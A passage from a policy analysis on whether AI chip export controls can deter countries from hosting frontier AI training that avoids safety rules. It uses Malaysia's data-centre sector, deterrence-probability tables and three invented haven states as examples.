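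The loss is small compared with the RM123.5 billion in approved investment because companies spend that money over several years, and they spend much of it on imported chips, which add little to Malaysia's own output. Most of the local jobs are in construction. A large data centre usually needs at most a few hundred permanent staff.

Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expected little effect on the Malaysian builders they follow, because those builders mostly serve large American cloud companies that do not need licences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. They thought Malaysia might gain if those cloud companies could not build fast enough at home. Delays are still likely. One analyst said an earlier American chip rule had held up new building contracts by six to seven months, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip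 sales to four Southeast Asian countries*.

A country under a full refusal would not have this protection, because American companies could not send chips there either. CIMB's worst case is therefore closer to the minimum Malaysia would lose as a haven. Malaysian hospitals and universities could still use AI models that run in other countries, but they would have to send their data abroad, and the foreign provider could cut them off.

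Licensing can also affect users who pose little danger. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, has a 6 MW AI platform used mostly by public agencies and researchers in Singapore. It told The Straits Times that it would work with the government to get the necessary licences (*Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*). The platform could run about 3,300 H100s at 1.8 kW each, including cooling, or 2% of the number in the worked example. A safety agreement that restricted only large purchases would not affect such a platform.

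#### How the government responded

Malaysia's ministers quickly promised to cooperate. On 18 November, Johari said that data-centre operators unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, his ministry had operators told not to host or serve them. A week later, however, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the chip rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports.

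He risked losing a lot of investment whether he sided with the United States or China. American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment Malaysia approved in those nine months, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion. A condition about safety testing might have been easier to accept, because Malaysia could have applied it to both American and Chinese developers without taking sides between its two largest foreign investors.

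### The case for keeping buyers dependent

Some American officials think it is safer to sell chips to a country they have doubts about than to refuse. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended the chip deals with the Gulf states by arguing that a refusal would push them towards China. A country that buys American chips writes its software for them, trains its engineers on them and needs newer chips in a year or two. If it later becomes a haven, supplier states can withhold those newer chips.

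The earlier deterrence calculation gives this argument some support, because a smaller chance of being refused chips is enough to deter a country that has more ordinary uses for them. Several years of ordinary sales could therefore make a later threat to withhold chips much stronger.

Selling also lets suppliers see what a country is doing. American operators know who rents their chips, and Nvidia can ask buyers to install its location software, but neither would know much about a data centre full of Huawei chips. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* describes a similar worry among Japanese and Dutch makers of chipmaking equipment. They argued that if their engineers stopped servicing equipment in China, they would no longer know how Chinese factories used the machines, and local engineers would soon take over the work.

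The New York Fed study found that buyers look for replacements. The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Companies outside the United States that already supplied them earned more revenue. Investors seem to expect the November rule to have the same effect, since shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose 7% on the day Malaysian data-centre shares fell.

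China could replace American suppliers partly because it has a huge electronics industry of its own. A haven would instead have to ask China for chips that Chinese developers also want. But a haven's dependence on imported chips gives supplier states leverage only if they are willing to withhold them, and they are least likely to do that to their best customers. Any chips already delivered would also keep working.

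### The case for restriction

The AI Diffusion Rule took the opposite approach, restricting chip exports first and relaxing the restrictions for countries that accepted conditions. Rhodium Group infers that the Biden administration also wanted to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. If so, the rule was also meant to make countries dependent on that infrastructure, but they would have to meet the conditions before they received many chips.

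If supplier states restrict chip exports early, they don't have to predict what a government will do later. A friendly government can lose an election or change its mind, and the chips stay in the country. If the country never had 146,000 chips, supplier states need not worry about whether they would be willing to cut it off.

Supplier states can bargain hard while China has few chips to spare. Rhodium Group reasons that Chinese customers would keep the chipmaker SMIC so busy that Chinese companies could not make competing offers abroad, and the United States could then attach conditions to its own sales. Malaysia's response fits this reasoning. Within ten days of the announcement, two of its ministers had said that the country or its data centres would have to comply, although Chinese companies were major customers.

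That advantage may not last. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the proportion of usable chips on its Ascend production line from 20% to 40% in a year, doubling output per wafer. A government planning its data centres for the 2030s might reasonably expect a better Chinese offer by then, and might be less willing to buy from a supplier that had treated it as a risk.

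Chip restrictions also hurt countries that never planned to become havens. The Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to only some members of the European Union, although the EU is a single market. Poland would have faced a cap and the Netherlands would not, even though both are subject to the EU's AI Act.

The choice is less stark for small orders. Supplier states could sell 10,000 H100s to almost anyone and attach conditions only to larger orders. The small sales would make the buyer's research and public services depend on American chips. The two approaches conflict mainly over countries that want several hundred thousand chips and can pay for them.

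### When the same threat serves other purposes

The United States has used access to chips to limit Chinese computing, reward military partners and attract investment. A government that meets a safety condition can still lose access to chips in a dispute over one of these other goals. The table extends the earlier calculation for a country that gets $2 billion a year from ordinary uses of chips and could gain $400 million a year as a haven.

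| Chance of losing chips despite complying | A refusal deters if its chance is above |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 58% |

Chatham House criticises American policy for being inconsistent, which makes it hard for allied countries to plan. If third countries come to think they could lose their chips however they behave, they have less reason to behave well.

A defender of frequent controls could answer that a threat nobody carries out is not believable, and Miller's study of nuclear sanctions supports this. If, before the November rule, a government saw a 10% chance of a refusal if it became a haven and no chance if it complied, the threat would not deter it. If the rule raised those chances to 30% and 10%, the threat would work, because 30% is above the 25% in the table. If the rule raised both chances to 30%, the threat would fail.

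Frequent use of controls therefore helps only if other governments can see why each country lost its chips and how to avoid losing their own. The November rule makes this fairly clear for diversion, because a data centre can check its customers and apply for a licence. It would not help convince a government that the United States cares about safety testing.

### Buying insurance against a cut-off

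A country that fears losing its chip supply can pay for alternatives before anyone threatens to cut it off. If it sees a 10% chance each year of losing chips whose use is worth $2 billion, its expected loss is $200 million a year, and it might sensibly spend up to that amount on protection. It could subsidise a second supplier, store spare chips or help local companies design their own. If many countries did this, supplier states would gradually lose influence even if they had never withheld chips from anyone.

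Chatham House recommends that like-minded countries diversify their AI infrastructure so they don't depend on one unpredictable government. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank told The Business Times that cloud providers might buy from several chip companies. For now, buying from a second American company would protect a country from a shortage at the first, but the Commerce Department could still restrict exports from both.

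### Concentration

Refusing chips to third countries leaves more chips in the United States. Refusing a single haven 146,000 H100s would make little difference, because that was less than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Refusing many countries would matter more. If half of the AI compute now outside the United States and China had gone to American data centres instead, the American share would be about 81% rather than 72%.

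The November rule exempts American companies, which also gives them an advantage in other countries. Analysts told The Business Times that the Malaysian market could shift towards large American companies as a result.

Concentration has an advantage for safety, since regulators can watch the five American companies that own most AI compute more easily than five hundred small ones. American law could also apply to all five wherever their data centres are. But moving compute from a haven to Texas would put it under a government that could regulate the training but does not.

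Withholding chips would also make other countries more dependent on American politics, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered when the company disabled two models in June 2026. Chatham House argues that an AI system is harder to circumvent, corrupt or bring down if nobody controls every layer of it. Supplier states could keep some control and some of this resilience by concentrating the largest training runs in a few countries with strict rules, while letting other countries have plenty of chips for running finished models. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce that division, because the same chips can do both jobs, so supplier states would also need to know who was using them.

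### Three imagined havens

The costs and effect of refusing chips depend heavily on the country. The table compares three invented countries. Each would earn $400 million a year by hosting four frontier runs, and supplier states would avoid $1.3 billion a year of expected harm if those runs did not happen.

| Imagined haven | Yearly value of its other chip uses | Its yearly chip purchases | A refusal deters if its chance is above | Suppliers' lost profit if nobody else buys the chips |
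|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with little capital or power | $100 million | $2.5 billion, paid by foreign developers | 80% | $1.8 billion |
| Rich energy exporter | $5 billion | $20 billion | 7% | $14.2 billion |
| State with Chinese backing | $400 million | $1 billion | 50%, if China sends no chips | $0.7 billion |

#### A small state

The small state is in much the same position as El Salvador. The threat would probably not deter it, but supplier states could stop the project by refusing the first large order. The benefit to them would exceed the cost as long as Nvidia could resell a little over a quarter of the chips, which would be easy while demand exceeds supply. If the government mainly wants jobs and investment, offering help might cost the supplier states even less.

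A backlash from a country denied chips is unlikely to do much damage, because China would gain little from sending scarce chips to one without the electricity to run them. That country could still let developers register there and rent chips abroad, so supplier states would have to monitor cloud customers as well as chip shipments.

#### A rich energy exporter

The energy exporter should be the easiest to deter, because even a 7% chance of being refused chips would outweigh its income from hosting, but its government may doubt that the chance is that high. Supplier states would lose more by refusing than they would avoid in expected harm, unless Nvidia could resell more than nine-tenths of the chips. They would also risk losing the country's investment and perhaps its military cooperation. The threat to refuse is most believable during a chip shortage and before the country has built much.

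Withholding chips late would mostly just delay a country. If it already had a tenth of a leading developer's compute, losing new chips would delay it reaching today's frontier by about 14 months, under the earlier assumptions. It could also buy chips from China. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, but that matters less to a country with cheap energy. A refusal would be most likely to backfire if the country saw it as part of a dispute over trade or oil, because it would then not expect changing its AI rules to restore its supply.

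Supplier states might do better to keep selling chips through American operators and require those operators to refuse developers who are avoiding safety rules elsewhere. The host country would lose only the income from those developers and would keep most of its industry.

#### A state with Chinese backing

The third state would get a total of $800 million a year from hosting and its other uses, compared with $400 million if it complied. If China could replace more than half of what the state lost, the state would be better off as a haven even if it were certain to be refused chips, so withholding them would not deter it.

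Refusing to sell chips could still delay a country that turned to Huawei, because four frontier training runs a year would take a sizeable part of Huawei's output. But supplier states would have no operators in the country, no location checks on its chips and no future sales to bargain with. If its government had been undecided between the two sides, the refusal could lead it to side with China. Supplier states would then need China's help to stop a dangerous training run, and China might give it if the model threatened Chinese computers too.
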